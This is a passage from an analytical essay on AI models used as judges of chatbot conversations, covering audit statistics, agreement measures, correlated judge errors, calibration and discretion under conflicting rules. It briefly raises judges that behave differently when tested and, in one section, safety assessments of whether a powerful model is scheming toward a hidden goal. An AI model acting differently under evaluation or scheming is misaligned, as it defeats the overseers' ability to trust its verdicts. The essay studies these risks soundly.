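For this judge, the sensible policy is for the laboratory to have a doctor read every flagged conversation and to accept the other verdicts unchecked. A doctor could read all 670 flagged conversations in about a week and a half. Only about one in 470 of the other 9,330 verdicts is wrong, but all 20 of those mistakes are missed dangers.

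The laboratory doesn't know these figures in advance, so it needs an audit. Suppose doctors reread 300 verdicts chosen at random and find no mistakes. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The judge in the table would almost certainly fail this audit, since about 15 of its 300 verdicts would be wrong.

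A judge that passed could still be dangerous. An error rate of one per cent across 10,000 conversations means 100 mistakes, and all of them could be harmful conversations that the judge let through. In that case, it would have missed half of the harmful conversations in the pile. The sample of 300 would include only about six harmful conversations, too few to estimate what share the judge catches.

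Auditing only the unflagged conversations is of limited help. With 20 harmful ones hidden among 9,330, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. The doctors would have to read about 1,300, which is nearly three weeks' work, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An easier method is to collect 300 conversations that doctors already know to be harmful and mix them in with the rest. If the judge flags all 300, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than about 1% of conversations like those.

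Every such figure applies only to cases like those in the audit. An audit in March is weak evidence of how the judge performs in September if the chatbot has new users by then, or if the judge has added rules to its rubric. It is also weak evidence if the judge behaves differently when it is being tested.

### How accurate recent judges are

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can be misleading, as it is for the judge that never flags anything, so many researchers report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. It ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The judge in the table agrees with the truth in 95% of cases, but chance alone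 would produce about 92% agreement, so its kappa is only about 0.40.

Several studies from the second half of 2026 report much higher figures. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged another model's work on 50 tasks and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared a later model, GPT-5.6-Sol, with three graduate annotators who sorted answers into three categories. Kappa ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, depending on whose answers were sorted. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) is closer to the laboratory's subject because it tests how AI systems that act in physical settings respond to risks. Two experts scored 400 responses and settled their disagreements, and GPT-5 matched their consensus with kappas of 0.87 and 0.86 on the benchmark's two parts. When other companies' models rescored five of the systems, accuracy scores changed by at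 most 1.5 percentage points.

These judges were given criteria, and in *EmbodiSafety* they had the same reference answers as the experts. The results are good evidence that current models can check behaviour against a standard that people have already worked out in detail. They don't show how well the same models do when the rubric contains no right answer.

Kappa was somewhat lower in law, which leaves more to professional judgment. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges with legal experts and found kappas of 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. But the benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because its mistakes are better balanced. For every answer it wrongly passed, it wrongly failed about 1.3, whereas the stricter Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed more than three. Balance matters for a benchmark meant to report a fair average. The medical laboratory might prefer a strict judge,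 since a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm that takes up five minutes of a doctor's time.

*Legal Research Bench* also reports that judges were not lenient toward their own model family, since each judge agreed least with the experts when grading models from its own provider. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because low agreement could result from excessive leniency as easily as from excessive severity. Testing for leniency also requires knowing the direction of the mistakes.

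The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), had more mixed results. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including leading ones from the spring of 2026. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, the best judge agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between these figures, because the 85% leaves out cases that people called a tie, and with two equally common answers, 85% agreement would normally give a kappa of 0.70. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the best judge reached 0.88, but others that had done respectably on preferences did badly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from fifth to twentieth. A laboratory that picks its judge from a general league table may therefore get a poor one for its own task.

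Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be both consistent and biased. They repeated comparisons and presented the two answers in both orders. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but clearly favoured answers in one position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but useless because its verdicts would not depend on the answers' quality. Earlier studies had often reported that judges prefer long answers, but this preference had almost disappeared in all 21 models.

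### Two older warnings and a way to use them

Some of the most striking failures come from models that are now out of date. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three AI systems took the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. Each wrote a legal judgment, and the official committee gave the judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100. GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case, gave them 88, 90 and 85. The marks for style and language were close, at least for the better judgments, but the committee gave every judgment zero for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each one 28 out of 30.

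Three papers marked by an old judge are too little to support a general conclusion about AI judges, and newer ones seem to do much better at law. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 passed 66% of items and the experts passed 68%. The Polish case is still useful because of the kind of mistake GPT-4o made. It barely distinguished the worst paper from the best, so no adjustment to its marks could have recovered the committee's ranking. If it had only added 50 points to every paper, subtracting them would have corrected the marks.

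In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges can contradict themselves, another fault that an average would hide. They asked judges to score answers from 1 to 5 and also to compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the scores and the comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs. Some preferences were also inconsistent with each other, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C. Much of the inconsistency came from the coarse scale, on which answers of different quality got the same score. Using a finer scale and an average weighted by how likely the judge was to give each score reduced the conflicts between scores and comparisons to 15%. The models are old, but a laboratory can easily repeat the test on a new one by asking for the same judgment in two ways.

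A constant difference between judge and doctors is much easier to handle than one that varies with the case, so an audit should separate them. UK AISI's statistical framework does this. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe it through an imaginary researcher who has graded 100 answers herself and wants to know whether an AI grader can take over. The simplest version supposes that each score reflects an underlying quantity

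φ = β₀ + β₁X,

where X is +1 if the AI gave the score and −1 if the human did. The difference between the graders is then 2β₁. If it is clearly below zero, the AI is the stricter of the two.

The researcher can add terms for other factors that might matter. A term for answer length shows whether graders reward long answers. An *interaction* between the grader and the model that wrote the answer shows whether the AI grader is more generous to one model than its general strictness would predict. The medical laboratory could add an interaction between the grader and the patient's age or language, and might learn that its judge is as strict as the doctors in English but more lenient in Polish. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so the laboratory can see when 100 conversations are too few to tell.

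Dubois and colleagues use simulated data, so their examples illustrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are. The framework also measures how far the judge's grades differ from human grades, so if the doctors and the judge make the same mistake, their agreement will look excellent.

### Asking several judges

A laboratory that can't afford more doctors could buy more AI judges, but this reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and the laboratory goes with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, at least two judges will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and the laboratory will have paid for two extra judges without reducing its errors.

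Real judges fall in between, and closer to the bad end than most people would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the models' mistakes went together, and converted this into a number of independent votes with the formula

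n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Differences in difficulty, such as some sentences also dividing people, explained only a small part of the shortfall from 94%.

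*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern among ten openly available models, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or different prompts did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training made errors that were more alike than average, but judges from different companies were also far from independent.

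Unanimity among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity among the same number of independent doctors. A second judge is still useful, because disagreements between the two can show which verdicts to check. But comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the cases where both agree and are wrong.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to identify wrong verdicts without knowing the right answers. On five benchmarks, a panel's majority verdict was wrong 19% to 37% of the time. Ba and colleagues give each verdict a risk score that rises when the panel as a whole is unsure, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict, and, where the data allow, when swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric changes the verdicts. In one case the judges were unanimous and wrong, but swapping the answers affected their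 verdicts so much that the score marked the case for review.

Keeping only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk reduced the error rate from 23% to 6% on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and from 34% to about 20% on one of human preferences. The laboratory could use such a score to choose which conversations its doctors reread, and would probably find more mistakes than by choosing at random. It would still need a random sample, because a risk score built from the judges' own behaviour can't detect a mistake that all of them make confidently, whatever the wording.

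### Whether calibration makes trust unnecessary

People who know how reliable a judge is may not also need to trust it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) defend this view in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*. They accept a thick account of trustworthiness, on which a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons, and they think present AI can't meet that standard. But their main claim is that AI doesn't need to meet it, because people need *calibrated* reliance instead, which means relying on a system when it is right and departing from its advice when it is wrong.

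Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment to help a human screener decide whether to open an investigation. The score may be wrong, and a child may suffer as a result. Dorsch and Deroy ask what would help the screener tell a good score from a bad one. A second number showing how reliable the score is would help, and so would an explanation of what would have changed it. Replacing the tool with a person of perfect character would not help, because such a person might know nothing about what predicts mistreatment. Giving the tool emotions wouldn't help either, since a report that it felt fear about a case would only leave the screener wondering why.

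Dorsch and Deroy do think that moral trust is useful when someone has no record at a task. Suppose someone asks a partner who has never cut hair to give them a haircut. The partner is considerate and will be careful, which can justify taking the chance. A system that developers have trained on data with known right answers does have a record, so Dorsch and Deroy conclude that people can rely on it without moral trust.

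The argument is persuasive for the screening tool, but one of its recommendations needs correcting. Dorsch and Deroy treat the *F1 score* as a measure of a system's confidence in a particular prediction. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught, so it describes performance on a whole set of cases. The judge in the table has an F1 of 0.41 whether the case is an obvious overdose or a doubtful remark about melatonin. A doctor deciding how much to rely on a single verdict needs something closer to the risk scores that Ba and colleagues propose.

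Another reply to their conclusion is that calibration leaves gaps which trust might fill. The cases a system meets in use are never quite the ones in its test data, so every task is a little novel. Somebody also has to choose which score to report. The same judge is 95% accurate, catches 90% of harmful conversations, has an F1 of 0.41 and is right in 27% of its flags, and a company selling it would have an incentive to report the most flattering figure. A general-purpose language model can also do so many different things that no one could measure its reliability at each in advance.

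Dorsch and Deroy anticipate part of this. They limit their claim to systems trained on data with known answers, and add in a footnote that using AI on novel tasks without the proper training would be bad engineering and contrary to ethical codes. But people now use general-purpose models as judges for many kinds of tasks, so the footnote excludes much of what needs explaining. The laboratory can reduce the problem by having doctors label a sample of its own conversations and measuring the judge's accuracy on them, but the next conversation may still be of a kind the sample did not include.

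It's less clear that a morally trustworthy judge would be the right way to fill the gap. People choose the score, and the laboratory can ask them to defend their choice. The reply itself claims only that a morally sensitive AI could be of some use here, alongside trustworthy people and sound institutions, not that one is necessary.

### Tasks that nobody can check well

Calibration requires someone who can tell right verdicts from wrong ones, at least in a sample. UK AISI's warning about mistakes that reviewers can't catch suggests that alignment research may have no such person. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in full, and distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from *fuzzy* tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise.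 For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The troublesome tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because a sample labelled by experts then contains their mistakes.

Their main example is a safety assessment that estimates the probability that a new AI system is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the findings apply to the powerful system. They also have to combine the results. Suppose ten papers each give some reason to think that the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks small. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence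 than one would. The nine judges raised the same problem, but here nobody has the correct answers needed to calculate the correlation.

Human science has often been wrong in this way. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues point out that there may not be time to correct a wrong safety assessment, since developers could release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

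They discuss two possible remedies and find both incomplete. Developers could train an AI on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they could find out only by evaluating the hard task. They could also break a hard task into pieces that people can check, but some pieces would still call for judgment, and someone would have to combine them without counting the same evidence twice. The most practical suggestion is to practice supervising on tasks that experts can check and other people can't. The medical laboratory could let staff without medical training supervise the judge, and then have doctors check the result. If the untrained staff had approved a great deal of bad work, the laboratory would have reason to doubt its supervision on questions beyond the doctors' own expertise.

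Most of the laboratory's own verdicts are not like this. A tenfold overdose is clear-cut, and patients who come to harm may complain, so some errors will be noticed. The argument applies more directly to a judge that decides whether a powerful new model is safe. The main evidence available in that case is a long record on easier questions, which is the sort of evidence Duede thought insufficient on its own.

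### What a moral agent would add

Once an audit has measured how often the judge misses a certain kind of harmful conversation, learning that the judge cares about patients would not change that rate.

Character matters more in situations the track record doesn't cover. The partner cutting hair will go slowly, and will stop and say so if the haircut is going badly. A judge could take similar precautions without caring about anyone. It could pass a conversation to a doctor whenever the conversation was unlike those in its tests. The laboratory could check this by slipping in some unfamiliar conversations and counting how many the judge passed on. The laboratory would still know less about the judge than people know about an old friend, so it should let the judge decide correspondingly less on its own.

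A conscience is also not enough to make a judge trustworthy on tasks that nobody can check. The physicists who believed in the aether were wrong, though they were presumably as conscientious as their successors. A morally responsible judge might be more willing to admit that a task was beyond its ability, but only if it could tell.

So trust can serve this function even if the judge isn't a moral agent. But as Ortmann's account implies, it still depends on moral agents to run the tests and report the results honestly. If a tired doctor skimmed the last hundred conversations in an audit of 300 and marked them all correct, the laboratory would still announce an error rate below 1%, and no one could tell from the numbers that anything was wrong.

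## Deciding cases that the rules leave open

An audit can measure how often the judge misses a tenfold overdose, because doctors agree on what counts as one. They may disagree about whether it is harmful to tell an exhausted user that she probably just needs more sleep. In cases like that, the judge has *discretion*, the freedom to decide what the rules leave open. People who depend on a human expert's discretion usually count on the expert to care about the right things. If a judge-agent cares about nothing, people need some other reason to accept its decisions.

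### Why a rubric runs out

Some gaps in a rubric come from ambiguous or vague wording. "Harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, as Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). The laboratory can remove that ambiguity by writing "physical harm", but that term still has borderline cases. A medicine that gives the user a headache for an hour harms her physically, but few doctors would want the judge to flag it.

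Other gaps come from conflicts between rules. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she feels tired and can't concentrate. A rule that answers must be accurate favours a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and perhaps a brain tumour. A rule against alarming patients favours telling her to relax and get some sleep, and a rule about referring people to experts favours sending her to a doctor. All three rules are sensible, but whoever grades the replies has to decide which matters most here.

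Writing more rules doesn't solve the problem. A longer rubric covers more cases, but its rules can conflict in more ways. Narrowing each rule removes some of these conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered.

### Officials and their dispositions

Governments have long had this problem with front-line officials, such as a clerk deciding whether a claimant's circumstances are "exceptional". *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes two reasons for leaving such officials some discretion. One, from Michael Lipsky and Herbert Simon, is that nobody could write instructions for every case. The other, from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, is that officials differ in their moral dispositions. Strict and sympathetic officials make up for each other's excesses, and some will question a bad instruction or report wrongdoing.

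Individual officials often lose this balance. Zacka (2018) argues that many cope with the pressure of the job by focusing on one part of it and neglecting the rest, often without realising. He describes three types of official who do this, the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver.

Vredenburgh argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) that AI systems in public administration are often more like front-line officials than neutral tools. In her view, they often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and an agency that uses them may end up with too little variety in its moral dispositions. Schmitz and Bryson think "indifferent" may be optimistic, since an AI system could favour the company that supplies it.

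According to the functional argument, a judge-agent can exercise discretion without moral dispositions, provided that it can handle open cases, behaves predictably and accepts correction. Whether this is right depends on what a disposition is. A judge may well feel no sympathy for patients and have no concern for fairness. But if a disposition is only a steady tendency to give some considerations more weight than others, any judge that decides open cases predictably has one. For example, a judge that regularly prefers reassuring replies to accurate ones gives reassurance more weight than accuracy. The functional theorist should therefore say that the judge's dispositions don't require feelings, and the laboratory should find out what those dispositions are.

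Vredenburgh's worry about variety is harder to answer. Suppose the chatbot refers a patient to a closed clinic in 100 of the laboratory's conversations. If ten doctors each read ten of these conversations, and two of the doctors consider such a referral harmful, the laboratory gets about 20 flags and learns that its doctors disagree. A predictable judge flags all 100 or none. That is fairer in one respect, because patients with the same complaint get the same verdict, but the laboratory may never learn that the harm is open to dispute. Adding judges from other companies would help less than adding doctors if the judges' leanings overlap as much as Kohli found their errors do.

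### How much evidence is enough

A case can also be open because people disagree about how much risk to accept. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt argues that scientists decide how much risk to accept whenever they choose a method. They care how often its positive results are right, how often its negative results are right, and how often it gives a definite result, which he calls its *power*. Someone who calls a tree an oak only when it is carrying acorns is almost never wrong, but she misses every oak in winter. Improving a method in one of these respects usually makes it worse in another, and the best balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

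The judge's version of the problem needs only a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation is harmful, and suppose that missing a harmful one is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, clearing the conversation has an expected cost of *pk*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is the better choice when

*p* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

If missing a harmful conversation is 20 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the judge should flag any conversation with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being harmful. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6 (16.7%). If a conversation has a 10% chance of being harmful, the judge would flag it under the first policy and clear it under the second, on the same evidence.

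Suppose the judge correctly gives each of 500 of the laboratory's conversations a 10% chance of harm under either policy, so about 50 are harmful. The 20-to-1 policy flags all 500, which catches the harmful ones but also raises about 450 false alarms that take a doctor about a week to read. The 5-to-1 policy flags none of them, so it saves her the week but misses all 50 harmful conversations.

Scientists can't negotiate this balance with every colleague whose results they use. Wilholt thinks research communities solve the problem by convention, for example by treating 5% as the highest acceptable significance level in a statistical test. The convention lets everyone know roughly which balance other people have struck, though it doesn't mark the objectively best one. Even so, he concludes in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) that trusting someone as a source of information ideally includes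 relying on her to have the right attitude towards the possible consequences of her work. A judge-agent may have no attitude towards consequences at all.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists have to trust one another. He thinks a scientist need only assume that a colleague is able to back reports with good reasons and tries to do so. A baseball manager relies in the same way on a hitter who fails more often than he succeeds. But Wilholt's difficulty remains, because people with different attitudes to error will disagree about which reasons are good. Evidence that is good enough at 5 to 1 may not be good enough at 20 to 1. It also isn't obvious that Machery's account makes room for AI, since this kind of reliance still involves an assumption about what the other party is trying to do.

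A judge-agent is easier to deal with than a colleague in one respect, because the laboratory can ask it for a probability instead of a verdict and apply the threshold itself. Doctors can then check, for example, whether about one in ten of the conversations that the judge gives a 10% probability of harm turn out to be harmful. The judge doesn't need the right attitude to consequences if the people who choose the ratio have it.

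This works when the 10% is doubt about a fact, such as whether the user has a kidney disease that would make the dose dangerous. It doesn't help when the judge knows all the relevant facts about the child and the melatonin and is unsure only whether to call the advice harmful. Then "10%" might mean that one doctor in ten would call it harmful, and comparing how bad the two possible errors would be can't show whether that doctor is right.

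Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, uses the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term *mixed claim* for an empirical claim containing terms that presuppose a value judgement. "The chatbot gave harmful advice in 2% of conversations" is a mixed claim. One response is to make such claims conditional on stated values, but Dung finds that the alignment papers he discusses don't do this in their abstracts. The laboratory could easily do it by reporting that 2% of conversations were harmful under its current rubric, with a missed harm counted as equal to 20 false alarms. A reader who preferred another ratio would then know to ask for another figure.

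### Measuring a judge's leanings

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how people and AI models use their discretion. They used two public datasets of paired chatbot replies, one from Anthropic and one known as PKU, in which people had marked the better reply in each pair. They then had GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair, if either, better fit each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

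When some principles favour one reply and none favours the other, there is a *consensus*, and the grader has no discretion. When principles favour different replies, they conflict, and the grader has to choose which principle to follow. When no principle favours either reply, there is *indifference*, and nothing constrains the choice. Principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

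A grader's choices in these conflicts show which principles it prioritises. Buyl and colleagues treated each conflict as a game, which a principle wins if the grader picks the reply that the principle supports, and gave the principles ratings like those of chess players. They could then compare two graders by the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. This *discrepancy* is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and 50% on average for unrelated ones.

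| Grader | Went against a consensus (Anthropic / PKU) | Discrepancy with people (Anthropic / PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% / 14.4% | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% / 0.9% | 35.1% / 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% / 7.7% | 52.8% / 16.1% |

GPT-4o almost always agreed with the consensus, but this means little because GPT-4o had defined the consensus. Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when a grader goes against a consensus. That seems too harsh on the human graders. Nobody had asked them to apply these 21 principles, so they may have had good reasons that weren't on the list.

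The rankings are more informative. The reward model, trained to predict the people's choices, came fairly close to their priorities, but the general-purpose models were further away. Training a chatbot with this kind of reward model did not give it the people's priorities. A Llama-3 model trained this way still had a discrepancy of 71% on the Anthropic collection, slightly more than before training.

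DeepSeek-V3's priorities were much like people's on one collection but at best unrelated to them on the other. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a general score whether a judge shares "human values", because people's priorities depend on who they are and what they are doing. The people who graded the Anthropic collection ranked "be helpful" low in a part that was about avoiding harm. They might have ranked helpfulness much higher at work.

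These models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current judges, but the method is still useful. The laboratory could select conversations in which its own rules conflict, have its doctors and the judge decide them separately, and compare how they rank the conflicting values. It might find that the judge puts reassurance above accuracy more often than the doctors do, which an error rate on clear cases would not show.

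### When a judge treats an open case as closed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a language model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the discussion in which people would have worked out what it meant. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", after a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is an obvious borderline case. A yes or no answer gives the librarian a clear instruction but hides that the book was borderline.

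The loss affects more than this one book. A choice between values now looks like the neutral application of a rule, and nothing prompts people who might have argued about the rule to do so. If someone later uses the model's labels as the correct answers for testing other systems, those systems will be judged by how well they match the model's interpretation of the rule.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who had a panel of judge models apply rules that Anthropic had written for its own models. On a rule about what benefits humanity, the judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues see such disagreement as a fault to reduce, for instance by making the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too, and they would worry more if the judges had all agreed. Their criticism also applies to the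 pipeline that Liao and colleagues built, which revises rules until a judge's verdicts fit together.

Each side is probably right about some cases. The laboratory can find out which ones by showing doctors the conversations the judges disagree about. If the doctors all give the same answer, at least one judge has made a mistake. If the doctors also disagree, the case is open, and forcing the judges to agree would only hide that.

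People also turn doubtful cases into definite ones. A doctor who ticks "harmless" on a form with two boxes leaves no more record of her doubts than a judge-agent does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that institutions normally settle what terms mean through procedures that others can trace and challenge. This is true of courts, but less true of the paid annotators whose unexamined discretion worried Buyl and colleagues. The laboratory could improve the records of both doctors and judge-agents by adding a third box for borderline cases.

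A judge can also miss that a case is open by following the letter of a rule and ignoring its purpose. Suppose the rubric tells the judge to flag false statements about the medicine a user asks about, and the chatbot describes a different medicine. The judge might note the mix-up in its reasoning and still pass the reply because it contains nothing false about the right medicine. At least one judge model has passed a reply on this kind of reasoning. The laboratory could add a rule about mix-ups, but that rule wouldn't cover other gaps in the rubric.

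If a judge applies only the exact wording of its rubric, the laboratory's count of harmful conversations will usually be too low, since the rubric won't list every harm. The count may be too high if the judge reads every rule broadly. But exact wording can also forbid too much. For example, a rule against naming doses would flag a chatbot that correctly repeats the dose printed on the packet. The laboratory could measure the problem by running the judge twice, telling it first to apply the exact wording and then the purpose of the rules, and having doctors read the conversations on which the verdict changes.

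### Sharing values and applying them

An investor may use a financial adviser even though she would rather not pay his fees. To let him make *every* decision, she would need the near-perfect agreement in values that *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes. Roughly, she would have to agree with his preference between any two options once she learned what he believed and wanted. She would need much less agreement to let him make a limited range of decisions.

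Suppose the laboratory treats a missed harm as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while its judge treats it as 5 times as bad. The laboratory would flag any conversation with more than a 4.8% chance of harm, and the judge would flag any with more than a 16.7% chance, so they disagree only about conversations in between. If the judge could be given any set of conversations, it might get one in which every conversation has a 10% chance of harm, and by the laboratory's standards it would decide all of them wrongly. For the laboratory's actual conversations, the number of wrong decisions depends on how many fall between the two thresholds.

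In the earlier example, the judge clears all 500 conversations with a 10% chance of harm and misses 50 harmful ones. The laboratory counts each miss as 20 false alarms, so these misses are as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Flagging all 500 would have produced 450 false alarms, so the judge's different values leave the laboratory worse off by the equivalent of 550. Suppose the only alternative is an older judge that uses the laboratory's own ratio but is less accurate, and misses 40 more harmful conversations among the rest. Those misses are as bad as 800 false alarms, so the laboratory does better with the judge whose values it doesn't share. If the older judge missed only 20 more, the equivalent of 400 false alarms, the laboratory should keep it.

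This comparison assumes that the judge weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other in a fairly stable way. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes a similar assumption, but acknowledges that AI systems based on neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with the context. If the judge had such preferences, the laboratory couldn't work out how much harm the difference in values would do. So predictability is valuable even in a judge whose values are slightly wrong.

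So a judge needn't share the laboratory's values if the laboratory can state them, for example by specifying how many times worse one kind of error is than another. Relying on a judge that doesn't share them is harder when the laboratory has only a few examples and a sense that it would recognize harmful advice. The judge then has to extend the laboratory's values to new cases, and the laboratory can confirm that the judge does this well only for the kinds of cases that doctors have reviewed.

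### Three policies for open cases

The laboratory can *fix the trade-off in advance* by choosing the ratio of costs and ranking its rules. This keeps the value judgements with people who can defend them. It fails when a case turns up that nobody anticipated, and the sign is a verdict that follows the rules correctly but that every doctor who reads it finds absurd. A badly chosen ratio is harder to notice, but the laboratory can check how much the ratio matters by recalculating the verdicts with a different one. If going from 20 to 5 changes three verdicts, the choice hardly matters, but if it changes 500, someone senior should choose the ratio.

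A second policy is to have the judge *refer hard cases to people*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for moderating online content in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same content policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the content policy, who may find that it needs rewriting. In Wilholt's terms, referral makes the judge's verdicts more reliable but reduces its power. It can also take a lot of people's time. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on each of 500 referred conversations, that comes to 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person.

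Referring too few cases is more dangerous than referring too many because it is harder to notice. A judge that doesn't recognise a case as hard decides it without alerting anyone. The paraphrase test will miss any case in which the judge gives the same confident answer however the policy is worded. To check for this failure, the laboratory can add conversations on which its doctors have already disagreed to the pile and count how many the judge refers. If it refers 12 out of 50, it is deciding most open cases by itself.

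The remaining policy is to *let the judge decide and give reasons*, as the laboratory did when it allowed the judge to add rules. This takes the least of the doctors' time, because a doctor can read a new rule in a minute even if the rule decides 200 conversations. But the reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict, and an early rule can shape all later decisions. Courts have a similar problem with precedent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some judges deal with it by deciding only the dispute in front of them and avoiding general theory. The laboratory could ask the same of its judge, which would then write a rule about several weeks of melatonin for a ten-year-old and leave cases involving other sleep aids or teenagers for later.

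When this policy fails, the judge's standard has often drifted. By the end, the rubric has forty new rules that the judge didn't have when it decided the first conversations. The laboratory can check the effect by having it judge the first 500 again under the final rubric. If many verdicts change, patients with similar conversations were treated differently depending on when the judge reached their conversation. A doctor should then read the rules that changed the verdicts and decide whether they improved the rubric.

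A laboratory can use different policies for different cases. Ratios suit doubts about facts, and referral suits conflicts over which doctors themselves disagree, at least when the stakes justify the time it takes. The judge can fill minor gaps in the rules itself if a doctor reads the rules it writes.

### What is left for moral agency

Schmitz and Bryson hold that officials can interpret instructions because they are moral agents. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow that only moral agents can interpret instructions. Lipsky and Simon's reason for discretion was the sheer number of cases, and Schmitz and Bryson's discussion implies that better information processing could reduce dependence on officials to handle them, though they don't think it could replace the variety of officials' moral dispositions.

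A defender of moral agency can add that a good official sometimes sees that the rule itself is wrong. The laboratory can tell its judge to report bad rules, and can test whether it does by planting one, such as a rule that clears any advice ending with "ask your doctor". If the judge applies the rule 300 times without comment, the laboratory has learned that it can't rely on the judge to report bad rules. If the judge objects, it has caught only a bad rule that somebody at the laboratory could think of. Objections are most needed for rules that nobody there recognises as bad. A conscientious doctor with different experience might notice such a rule, but so might a judge trained on a great deal of medical writing, and either could miss it.

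Another question is who has the right to decide these cases. The legal scholar Sancho McCann argues that an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion, and that people must preserve discretion and moral agency in the system around it. Patients who will live with a definition of harm can reasonably object that no person they could argue with chose it. Making the judge a moral agent would not meet this objection, because the right to decide comes from holding a position in which one answers to the people affected. A kind and responsible stranger has no right to write a hospital's policy either. The objection instead supports having a doctor at the laboratory adopt each rule in her own name.

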